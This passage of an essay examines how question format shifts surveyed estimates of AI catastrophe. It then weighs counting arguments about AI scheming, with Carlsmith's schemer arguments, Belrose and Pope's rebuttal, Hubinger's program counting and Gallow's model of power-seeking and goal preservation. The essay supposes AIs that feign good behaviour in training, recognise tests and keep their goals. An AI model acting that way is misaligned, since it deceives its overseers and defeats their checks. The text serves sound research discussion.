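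Fox and Clemen then gave business students a list of four ranges for the year-end value of a stock index. Either one or three of the ranges lay at or below 4,000. For the American NASDAQ index, which the students knew fairly well, the median probability of a value that low was 25% when one range covered it and 50% when three did. For the Jakarta index, about which the median student claimed no knowledge, the medians were 25% and 75%. The Jakarta medians are exactly what an equal split among the four ranges would give, although the students had been trained in probability.

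People's estimates depend on whether they have to give each outcome its own probability. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Listing Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford as separate options raised the total probability people gave to schools other than Wharton, but naming them within a single option didn't.

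An older experiment found a similar effect with a catch-all category. People estimated how likely various causes were to stop a car from starting. When the experimenters removed some causes from the list, leaving "all other causes" to cover them, the probability people gave to "all other causes" rose by less than the removed causes had received. The rest went to the causes still on the list. For the same reason, people would probably give too little probability to a catch-all for unlisted ways that AI could go badly, or well.

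### A simple model of the drift

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe this behaviour as a weighted mixture of evidence and equal shares. A simple version is

stated probability = w × v + (1 − w)/n

where v is the probability the person would give on the evidence alone, n is the number of listed outcomes, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Someone with w = 1 ignores the list, and someone with w = 0 just divides it equally. If the event covers k of the listed outcomes, the last term becomes (1 − w)k/n.

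When two groups have been shown different lists of options, one can solve for w. The decision analysts' medians differ by 15 percentage points and the corresponding equal shares differ by 60, so 1 − w is 15/60, and w is 0.75. The table gives the results of this calculation for several of the experiments. They are rough because they are based on medians and on the assumption that both groups had the same v and w.

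| Question | Equal shares | Median answers | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday the hottest day, 2003 | 50% and 14% | 30% and 15% | 0.58 |
| Sunday the hottest day, 2024 | 50% and 14% | 24% and 15% | 0.76 |
| Size of the decision analysts' society | 80% and 20% | 27% and 12% | 0.75 |
| NASDAQ index | 75% and 25% | 50% and 25% | 0.50 |
| Jakarta index | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0 |

Suppose two people are asked about AI catastrophe, which is a single option on the list. Both have a w of 0.8, close to the decision analysts' figure. On the evidence alone, one would say 1% and the other 90%.

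| Options on the list | Answer of the person who believes 1% | Answer of the person who believes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.8% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 76% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 73% |

The optimist's answer falls by a factor of six as the list grows, while the pessimist's barely changes in proportion. So the format matters most for people who think catastrophe is unlikely. Splitting catastrophe into separate options raises the estimate. Kauk asked the language models for one probability of catastrophe and then for the most likely of four causes. If a survey instead asked the optimist for a separate probability for each of those four causes and for "no catastrophe", catastrophe would cover four of the five options, and the optimist's total for catastrophe would be 16.8%.

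The model limits how low a person's answer to a yes-or-no question can be. Since the equal-share term is (1 − w)/2, a person with a w of 0.8 can never answer below 10%. Anyone who answers 5% must have a w of at least 0.9, and anyone who answers 0.1% must have a w of at least 0.998. The surveys below show that people give such answers about AI, so for them either the drift is weak or the model is wrong.

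### Does money remove the effect?

People might be more careful when they are betting. Ulrich Sonnemann and three colleagues tested this in 2013 with prediction markets, where traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens. The price of a claim can be read as the event's probability.

In one experiment, 192 people traded claims on share prices, sports results and the weather. The researchers divided each range of results into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group and the two highest for another. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that claims on a temperature of 20 to 23.9°C in the German city of Münster traded at an average of 0.354 and claims on 24°C or more at 0.496, a total of 0.85. In the group that traded a single claim on 20°C or more, the average price was 0.707.

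Across the experiment, two separate claims together cost more than the matching combined claim, by an average of 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sport and 0.149 for weather. Both groups traded three claims, so with equal prices the two separate claims would have cost 2/3 together and the combined claim 1/3, a gap of 0.333. The gap for finance was about 80% of that. The comparison is only approximate because prices in such a market needn't add up to exactly 1.

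Sonnemann and colleagues found similar patterns outside the laboratory. Caltech's *Psychology influences markets* describes 153 markets run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, where informed traders bet on economic statistics, and records of 6.3 million racehorse starts. Prices in the bank-run markets predicted the statistics adequately but were biased towards equal probabilities. At the racetrack, people overestimated outsiders' chances of winning more when fewer horses were running, as they would if they were biased towards giving every horse an equal chance, which is a fifth in a field of five and an eleventh in a field of eleven.

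So neither financial stakes nor expertise reliably removes the effect. These bets settled within weeks or months, so traders who had mispriced something could lose money and learn from it, but people who estimate p(doom) get no such correction.

### When 50 isn't a number

Some people write "50%" on a survey to say that they have no idea, not because their estimate has drifted towards an equal share. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) examined surveys that let people write in any number for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and found a suspicious cluster of answers at exactly 50. The cluster vanished when they offered a scale with explicit response options instead. They concluded that some people had been using 50 to express uncertainty, as in the phrase "fifty-fifty".

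Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, gave the same explanation for the excess of 50s in people's risk estimates. It may also explain why some people say 50% whatever the deadline, as suggested earlier.

A few such answers can change an average a lot. If nine people in ten put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% and the tenth writes 50% to mean "no idea", the mean is 9.5%, nearly double the other nine's estimate, while the median is still 5%. Medians are therefore safer than means for summarising surveys of p(doom), though they don't show how many people are seriously worried.

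### Four questions for AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, it asked about very bad outcomes in two formats. In the first, it asked researchers to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

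In the second format, researchers gave a single probability. AI Impacts used three wordings, each for a different group of respondents. The first was the question Kauk later put to language models, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second added a limit of 100 years, and the third was about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI.

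| Question | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | most of the sample | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row shouldn't be higher than the second. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, since people could also use AI to do it deliberately, and a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it. With samples of this size, a gap of three points between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The doubled median exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the next one up from 5%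 is often 10%.

Comparing the first two rows gives a rough test of the linear model. An equal share is 20% with five outcomes and 50% with a yes-or-no answer, so the model predicts a higher estimate in the yes-or-no format. The mean is 7.2 points higher in that format. Fitting the model to the two means gives a w of 0.76 and an evidence-based probability of 5.5%. That w is close to those from the experiments.

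But the medians are identical, which would imply a w of 1. The higher mean in the yes-or-no format therefore comes from the upper part of the distribution, where some people may have written 50 to mean "no idea". The two questions also differ in content. In the five-outcome question, "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction, and the question assumes that machines will surpass people. Both differences should have raised its answers. Since its answers were lower on average, the format probably had some effect, but we can't tell from these numbers how large it was.

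### One in thirty million

A much larger effect appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who wrote about it with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast various threats to humanity, and the institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The superforecasters' median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the domain experts' was 3%.

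The institute also asked 912 college graduates some of the questions, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to express the risk as "1 in X" instead. It first showed them ten known probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

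| Median probability by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the risk from AI was 600,000 times lower when people answered in odds than when they answered in percentages. It was higher than the superforecasters' estimate when given in percentages, but more than 100,000 times lower when given in odds.

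The follow-up introduced both an odds format and rare examples, so it can't show which caused the difference. Either could have suggested that very small numbers were appropriate. The odds format might do so because people usually see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where most numbers lie between 5 and 95, and see long odds for lotteries and lightning strikes. A further study could separate the two explanations by showing one group the same examples as percentages and another group odds with only common events as examples.

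Neither result is quite the partition dependence found in the earlier experiments, because both surveys were about the same two outcomes, extinction and no extinction. A fixed pull towards one half would have kept the second set of answers far above 1 in 30 million. The pull seems to depend on the scale people use to answer.

Most respondents in both surveys probably had no settled probability and made up a number on the spot, using whatever help the question gave them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the lower figure as the public's real opinion, without the bias that percentages introduce. Taken literally, that figure means that AI is less likely to destroy humanity this century than a given baby is to become president, which few people who had thought about both would say with confidence.

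The institute didn't give its experts and superforecasters the odds version. They were more used to probabilities, and many already had views about AI, so the effect on them would probably have been smaller. But even an effect a thousandth as large would lower estimates by a factor of 600, turning the experts' 3% into 0.005%.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the format?

Public estimates of p(doom) range from practically zero to 99%. Format can explain some of the differences between surveys, but it does little to explain differences between people who answered the same question. The 1,321 AI researchers disagreed widely even though they all saw the same wording. In the linear model, the answers of two people with the same w who see the same list differ by w times the difference between their real beliefs. The two imaginary respondents above, whose real beliefs are 1% and 90%,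 give answers 71 points apart whether the list has two options or twenty.

People may have different values of w, or imagine different lists when they read the same question. This could make people who privately agree give different answers. But if someone's evidence suggests 1%, a yes-or-no question can't raise their answer above 50%, however little weight they give the evidence, so an answer of 70% or 99% must have another cause.

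The format also doesn't explain the gap between Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics and their concerned group, since both answered the same questions. Superforecasters and experts were similarly divided in the tournament, and they did about equally well on the 38 shorter-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress.

Estimates might instead differ because some people know the arguments better than others. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in AI and got 111 replies. Respondents rated how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

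Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw future AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that badly behaved systems can simply be turned off. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit with this figure, since the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

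Safety researchers gave an average response of 1.57 to the statement "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The differences are large, but the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship in AI safety. People who are already worried are more likely to join such a programme and read about instrumental convergence, so their worry may have come before their knowledge of it. The response rate was 10%, so people with strong opinions may also be overrepresented.

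Field asked people whether they agreed with statements, so the survey can't show how many percentage points higher or lower p(doom) is among those who know safety arguments better. Knowledge alone doesn't seem to produce agreement, since the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study knew the arguments well and hardly changed their estimates.

More recent surveys have the same difficulty with who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) covers a March 2026 talk and debate about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 70% afterwards. They had chosen to attend, had just heard the case for extinction, and were asked to assume that nobody would impede the development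 of AI. The researchers surveyed in 2023 made no such assumption, so the gap between 70% and their 5% reflects differences in audience, argument and question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave far lower figures in mid-2026, but it was answering a question with a deadline and a different definition of catastrophe, so its figures aren't comparable either.

The effect of format therefore seems to depend on who is answering. It can determine nearly the whole answer for members of the public who have never thought about the question. Among specialists it may shift an average by several points, which matters far more if the true figure is 1% than if it is 50%. The specialists' largest disagreements must come from their beliefs and reasoning about AI.

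### Better ways to ask

Offering explicit response options removed the cluster of answers at 50%, though the options can suggest which numbers are reasonable. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) studied how 1,202 people interpret probabilities given by someone else. Participants were less prone to the fifty-fifty habit when they saw numbers, alone or beside words, than when they saw only words such as "likely". Using numbers therefore helps with reporting forecasts, but the study doesn't show that forecasters avoided the habit when making them.

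Knowledge of the subject also reduces partition dependence. In one experiment, people estimated how often different shapes and colours had flashed up on a screen, and their answers leaned towards 1/4 for four shapes and 1/2 for two colours. Seeing the objects more often and for longer reduced this tendency significantly but didn't remove it. Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove it either, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence in people's upper and lower limits.

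Asking each person the question with several different lists and averaging the answers will still overstate low estimates if catastrophe is always a single option, because every list raises them. The imaginary optimist's three answers of 10.8%, 4.8% and 1.8% average 5.8%, almost six times what the optimist believes.

The answers are more useful for estimating the size of the pull. Between the lists of two and five options, the optimist's answer drops by 6 points while the equal share drops by 30. So 1 − w is 6/30, or 0.2, and correcting either answer for the equal share gives 1%. Clemen and Ulu derived their own correction from their model and found preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. Nobody seems to have tried such a correction on estimates of AI catastrophe. Respondents who see both lists might well remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make w look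 like 1.

Such a correction also works only if people's answers partly reflect a belief based on the evidence. The business students' answers about the Jakarta index were purely equal shares, so w was 0. With a w of 0, v drops out of the formula, and asking more questions with different wording can't reveal what the students would have said on the evidence alone.

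## If most possible AI goals are hostile to humans, is catastrophe likely?

Equal credences can also produce a probability of catastrophe close to one. Suppose a superhuman AI could end up with any of a million goals, and only ten of them would leave humans alive and in control of their future. Someone with no idea which goal the AI will have might give each the same credence, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.999%.

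The argument that catastrophe is likely because most possible AI goals are hostile to humans is a counting argument, an inference from "most possibilities have property X" to "X is likely". It appeals to people who accept what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If a brilliant AI can have making paperclips as its only goal, its intelligence gives us no reason to expect it to care about people.

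The 99.999% figure depends on how the goals are listed. "Make paperclips" is one goal, or a thousand if every size and metal gets its own entry. "Help people" can be divided just as finely by language or kind of help. If someone divides each of the ten friendly goals into 99,999 versions and leaves the others alone, the chance of catastrophe drops to 50%.

### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, defends a careful version of this reasoning. An antiprediction is a claim that sounds startlingly specific but follows from spreading probability almost evenly over the possible answers. It startles people because they focus too much on a small part of that range.

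Yudkowsky's first example is a man who told a reporter he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning a new Australian lottery, since he would either win or not. The man should have assigned equal probability to each combination of balls, of which one wins and millions lose. "You won't win" is therefore an antiprediction, and so is "aliens won't have a sense of humour". The second sounds like a detailed claim about aliens, but it means only that they fall outside the small region of possible minds that resemble ours.

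The lottery example works because the machine is equally likely to draw any ball, but no comparable process selects minds. A commenter on the post made the related point that some human traits may be common among minds because they are useful. For instance, rhyme looks like a human oddity, but it makes poems easier to remember.

Yudkowsky also applies the idea to how long an AI might take to go from below human ability to far above it. He defends the possibility of less than a week, which sounds absurdly fast, by pointing out that human timescales are nothing special on a logarithmic scale running from the Planck time, an extremely short unit used in physics, to the age of the universe. Spreading probability evenly over that scale gives "less than a week" about 80% and "between a week and a century" about 6%. Spreading it evenly over years instead gives "less than a week" about one chance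 in 700 billion. Yudkowsky admits that this version of the argument is naive, and we learn nothing about AI from it without some reason to prefer the logarithmic scale.

### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

The best-known counting argument about AI concerns scheming. A schemer is an AI that understands it is in training and performs well there in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out the argument with an AI rewarded for collecting gold coins. The AI could earn high reward because it wants the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Those goals are fairly specific, whereas a schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it sees that performing well now will help it later. So among the AIs that do well in training, there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers.

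The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, concludes directly that training will probably produce a schemer. This conclusion follows if training is equally likely to produce each individual AI that earns high reward. Carlsmith sees no good reason to assume equal likelihood, because the kinds of AI differ in ways that may affect training.

He compares the problem to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. In a later version of the example, Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if each restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if each cuisine is equally likely. If Bob loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

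Counting possible goals also leaves out how powerful training is. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but factories build cars all the time. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. Training adjusts a network in small steps. If each step can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. The ratio therefore matters much less than whether training works against scheming at all.

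Carlsmith is persuaded by a different argument, which he calls hazy. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid them. The number of ways still matters in this argument. For example, Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that an AI behaves well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, since so few goals would lead to it.

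He admits that the argument is unprincipled, and that he may find scheming plausible partly because the people around him do. Overall, he gives about a 25% chance that an AI trained with standard methods would be a schemer, if it was somewhat better than humans, pursued goals coherently and understood its situation. This is an estimate of the chance of scheming, not of catastrophe, because a schemer might never get the power it wants.

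### Must neural networks memorise?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) attack both arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published on the blog AI Optimists. They construct a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. A neural network learns from examples. It generalises if it picks up the pattern behind them and can answer new questions, and it memorises (or "overfits") if it gets only the examples right. A network that generalises must give particular answers to new questions, whereas one that memorises can give any answers. There are therefore far more ways to memorise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

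They work out the numbers for an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits:

1. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, pairs of numbers to add.
2. There are 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998.
3. A function here is a complete list of answers, one for each pair. The number of functions is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has 430,100,829 digits.
4. The network saw the answers for 992 pairs. The number of functions that get all of those right still has 430,096,562 digits.

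Only one of those functions is addition. A function picked at random from the rest would get about one in 20,000 new questions right. The share of functions that would get more than half right is so small that the software Belrose and Pope used rounded it to zero. A calculation using logarithms gives roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet the networks learn to answer new addition problems.

The argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more functions, but in practice wider networks usually generalise better.

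Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others, and many had settings close to those of a good network. Ordinary training instead arrived at a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

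So training doesn't give every function the same chance. This refutes the strict counting argument if that argument assumes every function is equally likely. Carlsmith had already declined to endorse the strict argument.

### Is indifference the mistake?

Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether, and think both arguments fail because they rely on it. The principle seems to work for coins and dice only because people make them to land on each side equally often. If we assigned equal probability to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect to find it balanced on a corner or an edge.

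The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else, and Belrose and Pope argue that an AI's goals don't qualify. In their view, an AI learns many habits that apply in different circumstances, and "goal" is a word people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. Belrose later explained that this argument matters only to someone who still accepts indifference in some form. Carlsmith was unconvinced, since people buy plane tickets to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that plans as people do would have goals in the same sense.

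He also asked what should replace indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, we would naturally give each a credence of about 1/1,000, even though nobody designed the town to make that credence right. Belrose and Pope don't explain why this is reasonable but spreading credence similarly over AI goals isn't.

Their own estimate, that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less, needs separate support, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one. One of the positive reasons they offer is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This does support a low estimate, but they present it very briefly, and it seems too weak to justify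 0.1%.

### Does the hazy argument survive?

Carlsmith's main reply was that the memorisation example doesn't count against the hazy argument as much as it seems to. Before anyone experimented with neural networks, it would have been reasonable to think they might well memorise. That turned out to be wrong, but people who are uncertain must often give substantial credence to things that turn out to be false.

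He returned to Bob, whose town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week. Counting would have misled us about that, but we still don't know what he likes to eat, and it would be strange to become confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants.

An argument that training avoids scheming because it avoids memorisation must identify a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity might explain why networks generalise, but a schemer's goal could be very simple. Consistency doesn't rule out schemers either, because a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. Carlsmith is right about this. The success of neural networks is strong evidence against assigning equal probability to every function that fits the training data, but much weaker evidence about what a highly capable AI would want.

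The hazy argument still doesn't yield a specific probability, because ignorance gives us no basis for choosing how to weight the estimates. In Bob's case, averaging the two estimates gives a 62% chance of Chinese food, but giving the count of restaurants only a tenth of the weight gives 39%.

Estimates about AI also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Carlsmith's gold-coin example has four kinds of AI that would do well in training, so giving each kind an equal probability gives schemers 25%. His own estimate is the same, though he didn't reach it this way. If we combine the three kinds of non-schemer into one category, the probability of a schemer rises to 50%. If we instead give each individual goal an equal probability, it approaches 100%.

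### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had used a counting argument in a talk on deceptive AI, agreed that counting functions doesn't work. He said his own arguments had always been about the ways to implement a function, either as settings of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or as programs.

For example, suppose the training data are points on a straight line. Many programs produce that line, because a short program for it can be padded with comments or other material that does nothing. So there are many ways to learn the line, though it may look as if there is only one, compared with a vast number of ways to memorise the points.

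In the addition problem, storing 992 separate answers takes about 14,000 bits, whereas a rule for addition might take 200. In a program of fixed length, the rule leaves about 13,800 more bits free, and each free bit doubles the number of possible programs. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that store the answers by a factor of about 2 to the power of 13,800. This count correctly predicts that networks will generalise, so the memorisation example doesn't refute every counting argument.

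It is much less clear what this way of counting implies about schemers. Compare two kinds of program that differ only in what the AI wants and how it acts on it. A well-meaning AI needs h bits to specify the intended goal. A schemer can have any goal, so those bits are free, but it needs c extra bits for the reasoning that leads from its goal to good behaviour in training. The number of schemers for each well-meaning program is then

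2ʰ⁻ᶜ

If h is 50 and c is 30, there are about a million schemers for every well-meaning program. Swapping the two values reverses the ratio.

People who disagree about scheming often disagree about these quantities. Carlsmith suspects that h is fairly small, because any advanced AI will already have detailed concepts of honesty and human values and only has to connect one of them to its motives. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, Steven Byrnes suggests that c may be small too, because any AI powerful enough to be dangerous can already plan and deceive, so that ability needs no extra bits. But a schemer also has to spend time on its additional reasoning. Byrnes thinks this may count for almost nothing, while Carlsmith guesses that it outweighs whatever schemers gain from having simpler goals.

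Hubinger accepts that nobody understands the parameters of neural networks well enough to do the count properly. One critic therefore doubted that his earlier arguments could have been about parameters. Another objection was that a correct calculation would weight parameter settings by how likely they are at the start of training. That likelihood is a fact about engineering, so the calculation would not use indifference. Hubinger's reply preserves the form of the argument, but the argument has no result until someone can do the count.

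### Are friendly goals rare on every measure?

A bolder reply is that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because friendly goals are rare on every reasonable one. One of Belrose and Pope's commenters argued that however one weights the networks that do well in training, those that later do something we don't want vastly outnumber the rest. Another commenter asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out speech synthesis, or assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't cover. Nearly every possible way of generalizing from the training examples would have made those products fail too.

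A post from May 2026 argues that friendly AIs could take up a tiny part of a space of goals without being unlikely. It compares choosing such a space to choosing a map projection. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though Africa is about fourteen times larger. Describing something as complicated as an AI by its goals flattens it in the same way. The post also cites Bertrand's paradox, in which three ways of drawing a "random" line across a circle give three different probabilities. It doesn't dismiss all counting arguments, but it calls for studying the process that produces AI systems.

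A commenter objected that this only moves the problem up a level, because minds that value human happiness would be rare under almost all ways of setting up the space of goals. The author answered that the objection is a counting argument about counting arguments. That reply is fair, since "almost all" again gives equal weight to every item on a list, this time a list of ways to measure goals.

The commenter then imagined every possible setting of an enormous neural network's parameters. Some of those settings would produce a superintelligence, and only a minute fraction of the superintelligences would be friendly. The author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point, but replied with a comparison to all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Most of those organisms would have no legs, and many would be little more than blobs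 of brain. Yet the intelligent animals we know of very often have legs, because legs are useful and evolution isn't a random draw from the possible sequences. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, similarly compares these arguments to the creationist argument that nature could never have found a working protein by chance because hardly any of the possible forms work.

The example of legs shows that a rare property can be a very common result of selection, but friendliness may be harder to select for. An AI could pass its developers' tests by merely appearing friendly, whereas an animal can't escape predators by merely appearing to have legs. Training might therefore reward the appearance of friendliness as much as actual friendliness. The author concludes only that nobody knows how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces AI systems that don't kill us.

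The two ended up closer than they began. In the commenter's purely illustrative numbers, a random superintelligent network has a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly. Starting from a network that has already learned from human data raises the chance to about 20%, and further training raises it to perhaps 50%. The final estimate comes almost entirely from guesses about training rather than from the count. The author agreed that a counting argument can be a reason to investigate, as a growing mole is a reason to see a doctor.

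### What would an AI with random goals do?

Counting hostile goals also requires knowing which goals are hostile. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π has no hostility toward people. The usual reason for fearing it is instrumental convergence. It would probably try to survive, gain resources, improve its technology and keep its goals unchanged, because these help with almost any aim, and humans may be in the way.

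Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* and Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* both separate two claims in this argument: that something would be useful to an AI, and that the AI is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires. Every way the world could turn out gets a score for how much Sia would like it. Gallow assumes that we have no reason to expect a higher score for one outcome than for another, that scores are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that one outcome's score tells us nothing about another's. Sia chooses the option A with the highest expected score,

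EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

where D(W) is the score of outcome W, P_A(W) is the probability of that outcome if she chooses A, and the sum covers all the outcomes.

If Sia has just two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose A leads to one certain outcome, while B and C each lead to one of four equally likely outcomes. Averaging four scores halves their spread, so B and C are less likely to have an extreme expected score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, A comes out best about 40% of the time, and B and C about 30% each.
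- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others. She takes today's only if she likes it best of the five, so she waits 80% of the time.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes and changing them gives her a single one, so with scores from the same distribution she keeps them two-thirds of the time.

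Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. A preference for having more choices can even make Sia risk her life. If staying safe leaves her with no more decisions to make and a round of Russian roulette leads to further ones, she is more likely to play. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also questions the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

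The biases also make some actions more likely without necessarily making them likely. If Sia has 1,000 options, one of which is to exterminate humanity, tripling that option's chance takes it from about 0.1% to 0.3%. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

This is a useful correction to the idea that random goals obviously lead to disaster, but it depends on how Gallow spreads probability over Sia's possible goals. Under Gallow's assumptions, learning that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips gives us no evidence about how she feels about a world with a million and one. Real goals usually aren't like that. If Sia instead wanted as much as possible of one thing, and we didn't know which thing, resources would help with nearly every goal she might have, and a strong tendency to acquire them could reappear.

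In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says this is the step to object to, and asks objectors which distribution they would use instead. People who think catastrophe is the default outcome should answer that question. Gallow also grants for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, although an AI trained for a task might well be more likely to want to do that task than to want anything else.

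### Counting training runs instead of goals

Researchers can find out what training favours by training many networks and examining the results. The kinds of network that training easily produces will turn up often, and because researchers are counting training runs instead of possible goals, nobody has to decide how to divide the possibilities. Carlsmith said he would happily give counting arguments less attention if this sort of evidence were available.

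Carlsmith cites experiments, described by Mingard in 2021, in which networks with random parameters implemented simple functions more often than complicated ones, even before training. This bias toward simple functions helps explain why networks learn addition from 992 examples.

A 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, tested goals more directly. They trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When they moved the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to collect it, even though astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those games.

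The experiment counts against the strict counting argument, because training produced a simple goal both times. But the simple goal was the wrong one until the researchers changed the games, which they could do only because they had noticed the problem. Commercial products are a biased sample for the same reason. When a network generalises badly, its developers collect different data and try again, so the public mostly sees networks that generalise well.

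The evidence is weaker for scheming. Byrnes points out that the AI in the coin game was far too limited to scheme. Good behaviour from a more capable AI is harder to interpret. If developers train 100 systems and all of them pass every test, it could be that none are schemers, or that all are schemers and can recognise a test. Carlsmith therefore proposes research on traps, which offer an AI what looks like a real chance to misbehave, and on ways of examining a network's internal workings.

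Suppose such methods could reliably identify schemers and found none in 100 training runs. Laplace's rule would give a 1/102 chance, or about 1%, that the next run produces one, however many schemer-like goals are possible. That figure would apply only if the next system were similar to the first hundred, and a much more capable AI might differ from them.

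## Can any rule pick out the right set of possibilities?

Researchers can't count how often the future ends in catastrophe the way they can count outcomes across a hundred training runs. Someone who wants a starting credence from ignorance therefore needs a rule for choosing the list of possibilities. *On Having No Clue* points out that choosing the list whose entries are equally likely is circular, because we wanted the list in order to work out what is equally likely. Choosing the longest list works for a die, which has only six faces, but not for a length or a risk, which can take infinitely many values and so has no longest list.

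### Chords and cubes

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle's edge. He asked how likely a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the edge, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

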